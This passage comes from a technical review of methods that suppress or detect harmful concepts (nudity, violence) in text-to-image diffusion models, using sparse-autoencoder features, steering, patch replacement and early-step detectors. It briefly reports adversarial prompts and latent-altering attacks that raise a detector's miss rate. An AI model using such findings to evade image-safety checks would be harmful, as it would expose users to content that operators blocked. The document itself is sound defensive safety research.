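A segmentation model first outlines the object in each image. ESSI then calculates SAeUron's score using only the patches inside the outline, so the background can't affect it. ESSI also trains a simple classifier to separate patches inside the outline from those outside. It searches for the smallest number of top-scoring features, up to 64, that gives the classifier at least 95% of the accuracy it has with all the features. To set the suppression strength, ESSI checks how far it must suppress the features before a similar classifier stops detecting the object.

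Choosing the features with ESSI took 27.8 trillion arithmetic operations per concept. SAeUron took 250 quadrillion, about 9,000 times as many, although that figure includes choosing the strength. Two older selection methods took about as many operations as ESSI when Baker applied them to the same stored activations, so most of the reduction seems to come from not generating images during the search.

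SAeUron still removed objects somewhat better. ESSI's results improved when Baker chose the strength by generating images, but this reduced its compute advantage to about eightfold. The version without this step is probably most useful for a first pass over many concepts or layers, followed by image tests of the most promising features. It requires a concept that a segmentation model can outline, such as a knife rather than a threatening atmosphere.

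### Splitting and absorption

All these searches work best when a concept has a few features of its own. An SAE may instead divide the concept among many features, which researchers call splitting. Nudity, for example, could have separate features for bare backs, legs and chests. According to *SAEmnesia*, SAeUron had to suppress 205 features to remove nudity effectively from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Suppressing only the top few could leave much of the nudity in place, but suppressing hundreds is more likely to change harmless content too.

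Absorption, which is harder to notice, happens when a specific feature takes over part of a general one, so that the general feature no longer activates when it should. Suppose an activation has one entry for weapons and one for knife shapes, and a knife produces (3, 3). The SAE could represent this with a weapon feature, (1, 0), and a knife-shape feature, (0, 1), each with a strength of 3. It could also use a single knife feature, (0.71, 0.71), with a strength of about 4.2. Training favours the single feature because only a limited number of features can be active at once, and using one leaves room for others. The weapon feature then activates on guns but not on knives.

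If most of the engineer's test images show guns, the weapon feature will get a high score and look reliable, but suppressing it would still let the model draw knives. Absorption became known through research on language models, and the studies discussed here don't measure how common it is in diffusion models. A sensible precaution is to score features separately for each kind of weapon, injury or body part, and compare the results.

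Two concepts can also share a feature. In SAeUron's SAE, the same feature was the most active for both cats and dogs at 10 denoising steps, so suppressing it to remove cats would probably affect dogs too.

### Training the SAE with labels

Several researchers have tried to prevent these problems by telling the SAE during training which concepts are present. *SAEmnesia* starts with an ordinary SAE, uses SAeUron's score to find the best feature for each concept, and assigns that feature to the concept. It then continues training with an extra penalty whenever a concept is present:

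penalty = −log σ(v)

Here v is the assigned feature's score before TopK, and the sigmoid function σ converts it to a number between 0 and 1. The penalty falls from 0.69 at a score of 0 to 0.05 at a score of 3, so training pushes the assigned feature to respond strongly. Two further terms limit total activation and discourage object features from activating together with style features. The labels come from the prompts, which name an UnlearnCanvas object and sometimes a style.

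For flowers, the highest feature score rose 2.43-fold, from 0.0166 to 0.0404. A nearest-neighbour classifier using only the top feature for each of the 20 objects was almost as accurate as one using every feature. Using one feature per object also reduced the number of settings to test from 210 to 7.

Concentrating a concept in one feature doesn't necessarily separate it from similar concepts. In the main version of *SAEmnesia*, cats and dogs still shared their most active feature at 10 denoising steps, as they had before the extra training. The penalty for features activating together applies between objects and styles, but not between two objects.

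Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*, concentrated on separation. Their method, SAEParate, compares whole patterns of features and lets a concept use more than one. It first combines the feature scores from all patches of an image into one vector, giving more weight to patches with high attention to the concept's words. It then applies a contrastive loss:

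loss = −log [exp(uᵢ · uⱼ / τ) / Σₖ exp(uᵢ · uₖ / τ)]

The vectors uᵢ and uⱼ come from samples of the same concept, and the sum covers all the other samples in the batch. All the vectors have length 1, and τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. Suppose τ is 0.1, the similarity between the two matching samples is 0.9, and the batch has only one other sample, from a different concept. If its similarity to uᵢ is 0.5, the loss is about 0.02. If its similarity is also 0.9, the loss is 0.69. Training therefore pulls samples of the same concept together and pushes different concepts apart.

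SAEParate also adds an extra layer to the encoder so that it can draw more complicated distinctions. In a test on some of the UnlearnCanvas objects, the similarity between the average vectors of different concepts fell from 0.73 to 0.06. The contrastive loss alone reduced it only to 0.71, and the extra layer alone to 0.64, so the method needs both. In the examples that Kim and colleagues highlight, the features selected for different objects no longer overlapped. Across all 20 objects, the selected features overlapped much less than before, but some overlap remained.

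Reconstruction was somewhat worse as a result, with the unexplained share of variance rising from 17.2% to 21.7%. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that splitting and absorption can still affect their method.

*CASL* leaves the original SAE unchanged and trains a second stage that links the SAE's features to concepts chosen by people. Baker explains that calculating the loss for this stage requires running the U-Net and CLIP. This presumably lets training take account of a feature's effect on the image as well as its activation, which would address the weakness of SAeUron's score. However, it takes a lot of computation, about 56 quadrillion operations per concept in Baker's test.

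Baker measured separation by adding an object to images and dividing the change in a classifier's score for that object by the average change for other objects. *CASL* scored between 0.5 and 0.65, so its edits changed the other objects' scores more, on average, than the intended object's score. The other four methods scored between 1.4 and 2.7. This may be an unfair test of *CASL*, which its developers had evaluated on facial features in Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 50 denoising steps. The result still suggests that the method won't transfer easily to new models and concepts.

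### Which harms have a feature

The evidence is strongest for nudity. *D-Scope* searched the 18,432 features of an SAE for SANA-Sprint for the one that best separated nude from non-nude images, using 77 generated images labelled by people. It then tested that feature on 118 new images, including 40 harmless ones designed to be confusing, such as pictures of swimwear and bare limbs. In 98% of random pairs of one nude and one harmless image, the feature was more active on the nude image.

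Removing nudity with one feature is harder than recognising it. *SAEmnesia* assigned one feature to the prompt "naked man" and another to "naked woman", and suppressing both removed far more nudity than suppressing only one. The researchers suggest that one feature was not enough because nudity was rare in the training data, which came mainly from 30,000 everyday image captions. If so, adding more nude images to the training data might produce a better feature.

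SAEParate also distinguished between naked men and naked women. Suppressing the features for naked men eliminated all of NudeNet's detections of male nudity but left 78% of its detections of female nudity. However, NudeNet had detected male nudity only 14 times in the original model's images, so the result for men is based on very little data.

The experiments with SAeUron, *D-Scope*, ESSI, *SAEmnesia* and SAEParate don't include violence or hate symbols. Konovalova and colleagues reduced violent content in FLUX with averaged directions, so the model must contain some of the relevant information, but an SAE might not give it a separate feature. Blood may be fairly easy to find because it has a distinctive colour and texture. An assault depends on what one person is doing to another, and that information may be spread across many patches and features. Hate symbols are often small, and the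 meaning of some depends on the setting. For example, a swastika can be a Nazi emblem or a Buddhist symbol, and a feature for its shape would respond to both.

Some evidence on combinations of concepts is encouraging. Kim and colleagues trained SAEParate to treat pairs such as "dogs in a cartoon style" as separate concepts from dogs in other styles and from other cartoons. It blocked 94% of the target images while preserving more than 90% of the images that shared only the object or the style, a much better balance than ESD or SalUn achieved. But the SAE was trained on labelled examples of these pairs. To block nude pictures of a particular politician this way, a developer would first have to generate such pictures, which would itself violate that person's privacy and may be illegal.

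Making or possessing sexual images of children is a crime in most countries, and many of those laws also cover AI-generated images. Every method described here needs images of the concept, or activations recorded while the model generates them. Without a specific legal exemption, a developer therefore can't use these methods to find a feature for this material or measure how well that feature works.

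A developer could instead use lawful images to find separate features for children and for nudity, and stop generation when both are active. This could fail if the model has a specific feature for the combination that activates while the two general features stay inactive, a problem called absorption. The developer could not lawfully generate the images to check whether this happens.

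## Suppressing a concept during generation

Once an engineer has a list of features for a harmful concept, they can suppress those features while the diffusion model generates an image. The model's weights stay the same, so an operator can change the list of blocked concepts without retraining it. Cywiński and Deja designed SAeUron to work this way.

### SAeUron step by step

SAeUron changes the output of one cross-attention block in the U-Net. It repeats the same procedure at every denoising step:

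1. The block produces a 16 by 16 grid of activations, and the SAE's encoder turns each activation into a set of feature strengths.
2. SAeUron looks up the features on the concept's list and selects those that are stronger than their average on a set of validation images.
3. It multiplies the selected features by a negative number and leaves the other features alone.
4. The decoder turns the features back into an activation, which replaces the original.
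5. The U-Net carries on with the changed activations.

The new strength of a selected feature is:

s′ = γ · μ · s

Here s is the feature's original strength, μ is its average strength on images of the concept, and γ is a negative multiplier that the engineer chooses.

Suppose a feature has an activation of 3 and a decoder direction of length 1, so it adds 3 units along that direction. The table shows what different changes would do. The last two rows assume μ is 2.

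| Change | New strength | Units removed |
|---|---|---|
| Set the feature to zero | 0 | 3 |
| Multiply it by −1 | −3 | 6 |
| Use SAeUron's formula with γ = −1 | −6 | 9 |
| Use SAeUron's formula with γ = −20 | −120 | 123 |

Setting an SAE feature to zero removes exactly what it added to the activation. Multiplying it by −1 removes twice as much, so a feature with a strength of 3 ends up at −3, a value the SAE's encoder never produces. If normal activations range from 0 to 5 along this feature's direction, the modified activation is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike any that the unmodified model produces. The later layers have never processed such an activation, so their output is hard to predict.

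Engineers take this risk because setting features to zero barely works. Cywiński and Deja tried different multipliers for cats, dogs and towers. These are the average results when they suppressed 20 features per object.

| Multiplier (γ) | Target blocked (UA) | Other objects kept (IRA) | Styles kept (CRA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.7% | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| −5 | 73.7% | 98.0% | 97.9% |
| −10 | 94.3% | 95.0% | 96.4% |
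| −20 | 95.7% | 93.5% | 93.7% |
| −30 | 76.0% | 93.0% | 91.4% |

One likely reason is that SAeUron changes only one block, while the U-Net's other cross-attention layers still add the object from the prompt. Canceling their contributions may require a negative strength. But a stronger multiplier of −30 blocked fewer targets than −10 and did more damage to everything else.

The best settings also vary between objects. Cywiński and Deja used a multiplier of −5 for frogs and −30 for bears, and suppressed one feature for cats and 30 features for trees. One feature and a multiplier of −1 worked for all the styles.

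### SAeUron's scores and cost

The latest version of the paper gives these scores on UnlearnCanvas. SalUn, the strongest competitor overall, retrains the weights that matter most for the target concept.

| Method and target | UA | IRA | CRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron, styles | 95.8% | 99.1% | 99.4% |
| SalUn, styles | 86.3% | 90.4% | 95.1% |
| SAeUron, objects | 78.8% | 95.5% | 95.6% |
| SalUn, objects | 86.9% | 96.4% | 99.6% |

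SAeUron was better than SalUn at removing styles but worse at removing objects. When Cywiński and Deja used SAeUron to suppress 49 of the 50 styles at once, it blocked 99% of the images in those styles and kept 97% of the images in the remaining one.

SAeUron makes generation only 1.92% slower. Training took about 28 hours for the object SAE and 59 hours for the style SAE on a single graphics card, and each SAE covers many concepts. However, the training data should include the concepts the engineer wants to block. An SAE trained on half the styles blocked nearly 100% of the images in those styles, but only 51% of the images in the other half.

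Some serious failures don't show up in the average scores for objects. After SAeUron removed cats, the classifier recognised none of the dogs and only 3% of the rabbits. After it removed rabbits, the classifier recognised none of the cats. IRA averages over the 19 other objects, so a method could fail completely on two of them and still score 89%.

Removing humans barely worked, as the classifier still recognised them in 91% of the images. This suggests that harmful images of people may be hard to block, although blocking nudity doesn't require removing the whole person.

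SAeUron did well on nudity. Cywiński and Deja tested this with another SAE, trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4. On the I2P prompts, NudeNet detected 18 exposed body parts, down from 743, while the strongest version of ESD left 123. General image quality hardly changed, with FID rising from 14.0 to 14.4. The counts include armpits, bellies and feet, so they aren't comparable with studies that report the share of images containing nudity.

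Cywiński and Deja also tested SAeUron on the other I2P categories, with much worse results.

| Share of images that Q16 flagged | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | With SAeUron |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 44.2% | 45.4% |
| Harassment | 37.5% | 40.7% |
| Violence | 46.3% | 46.9% |
| Self-harm | 47.9% | 41.6% |
| Shocking images | 59.5% | 53.9% |
| Illegal activity | 40.0% | 36.3% |
| Overall | 46.9% | 44.6% |

The medium setting of Safe Latent Diffusion lowered the overall figure to 28.2%. Cywiński and Deja suggest that SAeUron works poorly on hate and violence because its features represent visible things, such as a cat's ears, and these concepts are more abstract. They expect it to work for blood, but these results give little reason to rely on it for blocking violent images.

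### Steering the text encoder

An engineer can also suppress a concept before it reaches the denoising network. Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, trained an SAE on the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4, using activations from the tenth of its 12 layers. To block nudity, they give the SAE a list of words such as "naked", "nude" and "topless", and add the result to the prompt's activations:

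x′ = x + W_dec · (λ · s_c)

Here x is the prompt's representation, s_c holds the feature strengths for the listed words, and W_dec is the SAE's decoder. The number λ sets the strength, and a negative value pushes the prompt away from the concept.

Concept Steerers applies the same shift to every prompt, including harmless ones, whereas SAeUron acts only where it finds the concept's features. In effect, Concept Steerers uses its SAE to build a single concept direction from a list of words.

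On the I2P prompts, the method reduced the share of images in which NudeNet detected nudity from 17.8% to 2.6% at a strength of −0.1, and to 0.36% (about 17 of 4,703 images) at −0.5. Kim and Ghadiyaram had trained the SAE on these same prompts, so this test favours the method. But the method also greatly reduced nudity on adversarial prompts that were not in the training data.

The constant shift seems to do little visible damage to harmless images. In a study with 22 participants and 50 pairs of harmless images, people preferred the steered image 44.7% of the time and the original 44.9%. FID rose from 16.7 to 18.7, and the CLIP score fell from 31.3 to 30.8. Steering increased the time to generate an image from 3.02 to 3.16 seconds, while TraSCE, the next best method for nudity on I2P, took 15.62 seconds.

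It's unclear how much the SAE contributes. Kim and Ghadiyaram also tried subtracting the text representation of the listed words directly, which either left some of the nudity or reduced image quality, but they show this only with example images.

Violence was harder to block. With the word list "violence, blood", about 44% of images from a set of adversarial prompts still contained violence. *SAEmnesia* also warns that a safeguard limited to the text encoder may fail against attacks that exploit representations deeper in the model. The causal tracing results of Basu and colleagues support this concern.

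One advantage is that models with the same text encoder could share an SAE. FLUX.1-dev uses a different encoder, so Kim and Ghadiyaram trained a separate SAE for it. Their example images show the method removing nudity there too, but they don't report a success rate.

### How steering damages images

A grey smear in place of the target object counts as a success under UA. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, checked how often this kind of damage occurs. They tested four SAEs:

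- SAeUron
- SAEmnesia, which the same team had developed
- G-SAE, a method from language models that also trains its features with labels
- the SAE that Surkov and colleagues trained on SDXL Turbo

They first measured whether steering produced out-of-distribution activations. For each object, they recorded the activations at patches where the SAE detected it, with and without steering. They then compared the individual values and the length of the activation vectors. The table shows the results for the median multiplier.

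| Method | Individual values outside the original range | Vector lengths outside the original range |
|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 27.6% | 51.3% |
| SAEmnesia | 28.0% | 44.7% |
| G-SAE | 18.8% | 99.5% |
| SDXL Turbo SAE | 83.7% | 100% |

The original vectors had lengths of around 100, while some of the steered ones reached 1,000.

The team then asked a vision-language model, Qwen2-VL, to look for visible flaws. It marked an image as bad if it contained a large blob that clashed with its surroundings, was mostly one colour, or showed a faint silhouette on a flat background. Without steering, it found such artifacts in 2% of images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 1% of images from SDXL Turbo. With steering, the rates were far higher:

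- 57% for SAeUron
- 49.8% for SAEmnesia
- 43.1% for G-SAE
- 61% for the SDXL Turbo SAE

The automatic rates probably understate the damage. Eighteen people rated a set of 150 images, and a majority of the raters found artifacts in 90.7% of the SAEmnesia images and none of the unsteered ones. On the same set, Qwen2-VL found artifacts in 39.5% and 10%, respectively.

Out-of-distribution activations are a plausible cause of the artifacts. The SDXL Turbo SAE had the most values outside the original range and the most artifacts, while G-SAE had the fewest of both. Vector length predicts artifacts less well, since almost all of G-SAE's vectors had unusual lengths even though it had the fewest artifacts. These comparisons are weak evidence because they cover only four methods.

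In Cassano and colleagues' test, 98% of the images that SAEmnesia had altered to remove nudity contained artifacts. NudeNet won't find exposed skin in a badly damaged image, so its low nudity counts may partly reflect ruined images. The usual quality measures can miss this damage because they use ordinary captions, which seldom activate the features for nudity.

Someone who innocently enters "japanese body" should get a normal picture of a clothed person. If steering ruins the image, it has little advantage over a filter that withholds it, though a ruined image may not matter if the user was asking for pornography.

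### Replacing patches instead

Cassano and colleagues then used the same SAEs to find the concept without using them to change it. Their method, patch embedding replacement (PER), has three steps:

1. Mark each patch where at least one of the concept's features is stronger than its average.
2. Extend the marked area by one patch in every direction.
3. Replace the activation at each marked patch with one from a randomly chosen unmarked patch of the same image.

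If the image shows a horse in a field, an engineer might replace the activations for the horse with activations for grass and sky. Every replacement comes from the model, so each activation is normal on its own, although it may be in an unusual place. The engineer also doesn't have to choose a multiplier, which saves testing six to nine values for each concept.

Replacement using SAeUron's features blocked 85% of the target objects with the extra border, but only 49% without it. Random patches also worked better as replacements than the nearest unmarked ones, perhaps because neighbouring patches still contain traces of the object.

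The table compares the original methods with patch replacement for removing objects.

| Method | UA | IRA | CRA | Images with artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 87.2% | 85.6% | 74.1% | 57.0% |
| SAeUron with replacement | 85.4% | 81.1% | 86.6% | 16.3% |
| SAEmnesia | 94.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% | 49.8% |
| SAEmnesia with replacement | 91.4% | 91.9% | 98.0% | 15.5% |
| G-SAE | 78.1% | 96.1% | 95.6% | 43.1% |
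| G-SAE with replacement | 94.0% | 96.1% | 95.9% | 22.5% |
| SDXL Turbo SAE | 13.9% | 85.6% | Not tested | 61.0% |
| SDXL Turbo SAE with replacement | 14.4% | 86.1% | Not tested | 8.0% |

Replacement greatly reduced artifacts compared with steering for all four SAEs. It also blocked more objects with G-SAE, but slightly fewer with SAeUron and SAEmnesia. With the SDXL Turbo SAE, neither approach removed many objects. Steering damaged most of the images and still left the object recognisable in 86% of them.

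Published scores for SAeUron differ, so comparisons with it need some caution. Cassano and colleagues list an IRA of 85.6% and a CRA of 74.1%, while the latest version of SAeUron reports about 95.5% for both, with a lower UA of 78.8%. The apparent gain in CRA therefore depends on which SAeUron results are used. The three scores in the latest version average 90.0%, compared with 84.4% for SAeUron with replacement. *SAEmnesia* reports an improvement of 9.22 percentage points over SAeUron, but the improvement over the latest scores is only about 1.6 points.

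The reduction in artifacts is more convincing, because people saw it too. In the set of 150 images, a majority of raters found artifacts in 10% of the images made with replacement, compared with 90.7% for SAEmnesia. In a second study, 26 people compared 47 pairs of images and gave 1,183 judgements:

| Judgement | Share |
|---|---|
| Preferred replacement | 74.8% |
| Preferred SAEmnesia | 3.6% |
| Both bad | 19.5% |
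| Both good | 2.1% |

So replacement won 95.5% of the comparisons in which people had a preference, but about a fifth of the time they disliked both images.

Replacement didn't help with every concept. These are the artifact rates for five objects when Cassano and colleagues used SAeUron's features.

| Object | Steering | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 98.0% | 3.9% |
| Cats | 88.2% | 27.5% |
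| Bears | 74.5% | 5.9% |
| Dogs | 56.9% | 52.9% |
| Humans | 31.4% | 31.4% |

Cassano and colleagues attribute such differences to how well the SAE detects each object. If the SAE marks the wrong patches, replacement leaves part of the object in place or removes something else. The lack of improvement for humans is a concern because most harms that safety engineers want to block involve people.

For nudity, the team counted exposed body parts in images from the I2P prompts. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 743 without any intervention.

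| Features used | Steering | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 18 | 21 |
| SAEmnesia, one feature | 47 | 27 |
| SAEmnesia, two features | 9 | 7 |

Both approaches removed nearly all the detected nudity, but replacement damaged fewer images. For SAEmnesia, it reduced the share of altered images with visible flaws from 98% to 39.7%. Replacement had mixed results against adversarial prompts, and it made SAeUron easier to defeat.

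These experiments suggest that a feature that locates a concept well can still be poor at removing it, as researchers had already found with language models. An engineer with a reliable SAE feature for nudity should probably try replacement before negative multipliers. But Cassano and colleagues tested replacement only on U-Nets. In a diffusion transformer with joint attention, replacing image patches at one layer might not be enough, because the text tokens could reintroduce the concept.

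### Steering diffusion transformers

*Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeDIG, a steering method for FLUX.1 Dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. SafeDIG pairs each harmful prompt with a safe version that has as few changes as possible. It then subtracts the activations for the harmful prompt from those for the safe one, and trains an SAE on the differences.

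The engineer can apply SafeDIG to the text encoder, to blocks in the middle of the network where text and image information mix, or to later blocks closer to the final image. SafeDIG scores each position before training any SAEs. The score is higher if the differences between activations match the harmful category and the image, and if the planned change is stable. It is lower if the change would be large or require a lot of computation.

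SafeDIG then changes the activations in one of two ways. Blend mixes the original activation a with a safer version â from the SAE:

a′ = (1 − β) · a + β · â

With the default β of 0.2 on FLUX, the result keeps 80% of the original activation. This should produce less extreme activations than SAeUron's large negative multipliers. Xue and colleagues found that image quality fell sharply when Blend was too strong.

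The other operation, Repel, uses only the harmful features to build a reconstruction, â_harm, and moves the activation away from it:

a′ = a − γ · (â_harm − a)

Suppose an activation is (5, 2), where the first entry represents the harmful concept, and the SAE reconstructs the harmful part perfectly as (5, 0). With γ at 0.2, Repel gives (5, 2.4). The harmful entry stays the same while the other grows, so with a perfect reconstruction the formula weakens the harmful concept only relative to the rest of the activation.

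Xue and colleagues tested whether protection learned from some harms would carry over to another. They trained the SAE on six of the I2P categories, then adapted it to sexual content with a small number of examples, changing only the decoder so the features stayed the same. They generated ten images for each I2P prompt and counted an image as unsafe if either NudeNet or Q16 flagged it.

They report two measures:

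- The per-image rate is the share of all images that are unsafe.
- The per-prompt rate is the share of prompts for which at least one of the ten images is unsafe.

The table shows the overall results. SAFREE filters harmful meanings out of the prompt. Xue and colleagues had to adapt SAFREE, ESD and SAeUron to work with diffusion transformers.

| Method | FLUX.1 Dev, per prompt | FLUX.1 Dev, per image | SD 3.5 Large, per prompt | SD 3.5 Large, per image |
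|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 53.97% | 24.74% | 77.79% | 45.71% |
| SafeDIG | 38.01% | 11.51% | 55.36% | 25.69% |
| SAeUron | 57.31% | 21.02% | 84.11% | 39.64% |
| ESD | 58.47% | 23.05% | 64.81% | 35.90% |
| SAFREE | 61.34% | 30.06% | 67.00% | 36.76% |

SafeDIG had the lowest rates on both models. On FLUX, it cut the per-image rate of sexual content from 16.5% to 8.0% and of violence from 23.7% to 9.6%. The violence result is encouraging because SAeUron did poorly on that category in Stable Diffusion 1.4. But violence was one of SafeDIG's training categories, so the result doesn't show whether the protection extends to new harms.

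### Why the two measures disagree

With SAeUron, the per-image rate fell on both models while the per-prompt rate rose. This can happen when a method makes unsafe images less common but spreads them across more prompts.

| | Unsafe images from prompt A | Unsafe images from prompt B | Per-image rate | Per-prompt rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 6 | 0 | 30% | 50% |
| After | 2 | 2 | 20% | 100% |

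The results for FLUX show the same pattern. With SAeUron, more prompts produced at least one unsafe image, but those prompts produced fewer unsafe images on average (3.7 out of ten, compared with 4.6 without protection).

Some of the increase could come from detector errors, which the per-prompt rate magnifies. If the detectors wrongly flagged 2% of safe images at random, then with ten images per prompt they would flag at least one image for 18% of prompts that produced only safe images (1 − 0.98¹⁰). Steering might cause more false alarms if it makes images look strange. The SAeUron results may also reflect Xue and colleagues' adaptation more than the original method, which was designed for U-Nets.

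Xue and colleagues also tested SafeDIG's adapted SAE at each of three positions in FLUX, without using the scores to choose among them.

| Position | Per prompt | Per image |
|---|---|---|
| Text encoder | 56.03% | 20.51% |
| Middle block | 54.28% | 18.93% |
| Late block | 60.11% | 24.40% |
| Full SafeDIG | 38.01% | 11.51% |

The middle block worked best, but none of the three positions lowered the per-prompt rate below the 53.97% measured without protection. The full method did much better, although the scoring step only chooses a position and whether to use Blend or Repel. It isn't clear why those choices would make such a large difference, so other researchers should try to reproduce the result.

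The per-image rate estimates how often someone will see a harmful image by accident. The per-prompt rate matters more if the service shows several images at once, or if users can keep trying until they get a harmful one. By the per-prompt measure, even SafeDIG left 38% of the I2P prompts unsafe on FLUX and 55% on Stable Diffusion 3.5.

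## Detecting harmful content before the image is finished

An engineer can also read a model's activations without changing them. A detector checks the activations in the early denoising steps for a harmful concept, and the operator stops the generation if the detector finds one. The check doesn't alter the images that pass it, so it avoids the artifacts that steering can cause. Its main drawbacks are that it can miss harmful images and block harmless ones.

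### What the early steps contain

A half-finished latent is mostly noise, but an engineer can use the network's noise estimate to predict the finished latent. Rearranging the noising formula gives:

ẑ₀ = (zₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε̂) / √ᾱₜ

If ᾱₜ is 0.25, one number in the latent is 1.2, and the estimated noise there is 0.9, the predicted final value is (1.2 − 0.866 × 0.9) / 0.5, or about 0.84. In *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, Han and Lee (2026) decoded such predictions from three versions of Stable Diffusion and used CLIP to compare them with the final images. The similarity passed 0.90 only when about 15 of 50 steps remained.

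A detector may not need such a close match. In *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems*, Liu, Zhang and Long (2025) gave Stable Diffusion a prompt about a girl covered with blood for the first step, then switched to a prompt about a dog on grass. The final image still contained blood. This is only one example, but it fits Tinaz and colleagues' finding that the first step already gives a rough idea of the layout.

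Early checks are less suited to image editing. *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that harmful content from a prompt enters the image in the first few steps, but harmful content from a reference picture keeps entering through most of the process.

### Reading the predicted noise

The simplest detector is a small classifier that takes the noise estimate as input. In *Seeing It Before It Happens*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained one called IGD (in-generation detection) on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They used 1,400 I2P prompts as harmful examples and 1,400 captions of everyday photographs from the COCO dataset as harmless ones. They tested it on 647 new prompts of each kind.

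| Denoising step | Accuracy | False alarms when IGD catches 95% of harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91.0% | 26.1% |
| 15 | 80.8% | 53.6% |
| 30 | 85.0% | 35.7% |
| 50 | 90.3% | 20.6% |

IGD did better on adversarial prompts about sexual content, with 94% accuracy and a 7% false alarm rate at step 5, although its training included no such prompts.

These results probably overstate how well IGD recognises harmful images. The test counted every I2P prompt as harmful, whatever image the model generated. When Liu and colleagues labelled images generated from I2P prompts, only 32% were unsafe. The I2P and COCO prompts also differ in style, so a classifier could separate them partly on that basis. I2P prompts come from Lexica users, who often name artists and rendering effects, while COCO captions are plain descriptions.

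### Reading cross-attention features

Liu and colleagues generated ten images from each of 7,640 prompts, using different random seeds, and had GPT-4o-mini label each of the 76,400 images with help from OpenAI's moderation model. People checked about 10% of the labels. The same prompt often produced both safe and unsafe images, so a filter that uses only the prompt must misclassify some of the images.

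The Wukong detector reads the last cross-attention layer of SDXL's U-Net at step 10. Words for seven kinds of harm supply the queries and the image positions supply the keys, which reverses the layer's usual roles, so the attention weights show where the image matches each kind of harm. A small trained network turns the result into seven probabilities, and the system stops if any exceeds 0.5.

Wukong was 94.5% accurate on new prompts from its own dataset, 92.3% on a dataset called CoPro and 85.8% on I2P. The best text filter reached about 75% on each. Wukong did better than chance even at the first denoising step and performed best within the first ten. It takes about 1.9 seconds to decide, compared with more than 10 seconds to generate a full image and classify it. But it depends on separate cross-attention layers, so it would have to be redesigned for FLUX or Qwen-Image.

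### One detector for several models

Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *FlowGuard*, avoid this problem by turning each model's latent into a small, blurry picture. Each model needs its own linear decoder:

x̂ = W · zₜ + b

This decoder needs much less computation than the model's own, and about 100 pairs of latents and images are enough to train a usable one. FlowGuard then filters out fine detail, which is mostly noise at this stage, and passes the picture to one image classifier shared by all the models. Training starts with nearly finished pictures and gradually adds noisier ones.

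At step 20 of 50, FlowGuard's predictions matched people's labels for the finished images 86–91% of the time on the five models used in its training, including FLUX.1 and FLUX.2. On four other models, accuracy ranged from 74% for SDXL to 89% for Z-Image, an open diffusion transformer. FlowGuard missed about a third of the unsafe images from SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5. One classifier designed for finished images flagged every partly generated image as unsafe, so existing image filters can't simply be run earlier.

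### Comparing activations with and without the prompt

Classifier-free guidance already runs the network with and without the prompt at each step. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, use the difference between the two sets of activations at one middle block:

D = h(prompt) − h(empty prompt)

CSTI (conditional semantic trajectory interception) summarises each channel of D by its mean and its root mean square (RMS) over all image positions. The RMS captures differences that cancel out in the mean. For example, if a channel's differences at four positions are 2, −2, 2 and −2, the mean is 0 but the RMS is 2. CSTI collects these numbers at steps 5, 10 and 15, and a linear classifier uses them to make one decision after step 15.

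Each detector needs only 144 harmful and 256 harmless examples, but every combination of model and harm needs its own detector. Li and colleagues set each method's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of 300 harmless prompts. Across five models, CSTI then caught an average of 92–96% of harmful prompts, compared with 76–91% for IGD and 76–87% for Wukong. Step 5 alone was enough to catch 88% of nudity prompts and 85% of violence prompts.

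Like the IGD results, these measure detection of harmful prompts rather than harmful images. CSTI also needs both sets of activations, including those from the empty prompt, so in this form it can't work on a model that runs without one.

| Detector | What it reads | Decision after | Labels based on | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGD | Predicted noise | Step 5 | Prompts | 91% accuracy on ordinary prompts |
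| Wukong | Cross-attention features | Step 10 | Images | 86–95% accuracy |
| FlowGuard | Rough picture made from the latent | Step 20 | Images | 74–91% accuracy |
| CSTI | Difference in activations | Step 15 | Prompts | 92–96% caught at 5% false alarms |

### Rerouting instead of stopping

A system can also respond to an alarm by changing the image, so a false alarm alters a harmless picture instead of blocking it. In Han and Lee's system, a small network trained to imitate NudeNet and OpenAI's moderation tool checks the predicted finished latent every five steps. A second network, trained by reinforcement learning, sets the strength of the intervention. The intervention weakens the parts of the noise estimate that the user's prompt and an unsafe prompt both push in the same direction.

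In Stable Diffusion 1.5, this lowered the share of unsafe images from 41% to 21% on ordinary prompts and from 49% to 17% on adversarial ones. SAFREE reached 21% and 20%, so it did worse only on adversarial prompts. FID rose from 14.4 to 15.8.

Han and Lee also tested attacks that altered the latent during generation. The detector's miss rate rose from 4% to 13% when the attack targeted the detector directly, and to 17% when it targeted the whole control system. An attacker who can alter latents usually controls the computer running the model, and could remove the detector instead.

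Some systems combine several checks. *InGuard* (2026) first examines the text encoder's output and blocks, allows or modifies the request. If the request isn't blocked, it then checks the latent at a chosen denoising step.

### How early detection compares with other safeguards

Developers can act before, during or after generation.

| Safeguard | Main strength | Main weakness | Part of released weights? |
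|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | The model sees fewer harmful examples | The model may still combine harmless concepts into a harmful image | Yes |
| Fine-tuning before release | Changes what the model draws | Can damage other concepts, and further training can undo it | Yes |
| Prompt filter | Stops a request before generation starts | Misses harmful images from innocent wording | No |
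| Early detector | Reads how the model is responding to the prompt | Has to judge an unfinished image | No |
| Classifier on finished images | Checks the picture the user would receive | Requires a full generation | No |

Liu and colleagues write that leading commercial systems, such as Google's Imagen in Gemini, stop generation or withhold the image when they detect harmful content.

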